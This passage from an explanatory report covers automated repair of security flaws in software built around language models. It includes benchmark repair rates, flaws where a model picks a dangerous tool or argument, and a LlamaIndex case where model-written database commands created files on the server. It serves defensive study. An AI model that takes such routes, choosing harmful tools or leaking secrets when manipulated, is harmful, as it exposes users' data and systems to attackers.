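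Those figures come from the same benchmark that guided the search, so they may overstate the result. On a broader test of unsafe behaviour, using a smaller model, the system lowered the failure rate only from 82.6% to 62.0%, and the agent became less helpful. Wang and colleagues mention two related tools from 2026. Self-Harness revises an agent's code after observed failures, and SHE does the same for its safety components.

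General-purpose coding agents can also write patches, but they do not yet reliably fix flaws that involve a language model. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 41 real flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a language model's output or decisions. They tested 20 combinations of repair tool and model, and counted a repair only if it blocked several versions of the attack and broke none of the software's normal functions. On average, the tools repaired 25.8% of the flaws. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54%.

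Results were worst for the kinds of flaw behind many data leaks. Seven of the flaws let a model choose a dangerous tool or argument, and no combination repaired more than two of them. Another four involved unsafe display of the model's output, and 15 of the 20 combinations repaired none. Among the failed attempts, the most common problem with every tool was a patch that didn't stop the attack, at 27 to 44%. Another 11 to 25% stopped the attack but broke something else.

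The 41 flaws come from public software, so this test is harder and more realistic than one using five applications from one laboratory. It is also stricter, since a repair that made an application fail a quarter of its legitimate tasks would not pass. Only two of Shukla and colleagues' five applications, the email responder and the trip planner, would pass based on the published figures. However, the repair tools were at a disadvantage because they had no equivalent of the pipeline's ten cycles of attack and repair.

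A failed patch for LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, illustrates what to look for in a review. In LlamaIndex, a model could write a database command that created files on the server. A repair tool's patch rejected any command that contained certain words, including "attach", which also blocked harmless queries that used the word. The developers' own fix blocked the dangerous operation itself in the database, however the command was worded.

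Someone reviewing an automatic patch to the sales assistant can apply the same test. A patch that scans outgoing emails for the word "password" would block a customer's question about resetting one and miss a leaked key sent without that word. A patch that moves the key to a broker closes the leak route without reading the email.
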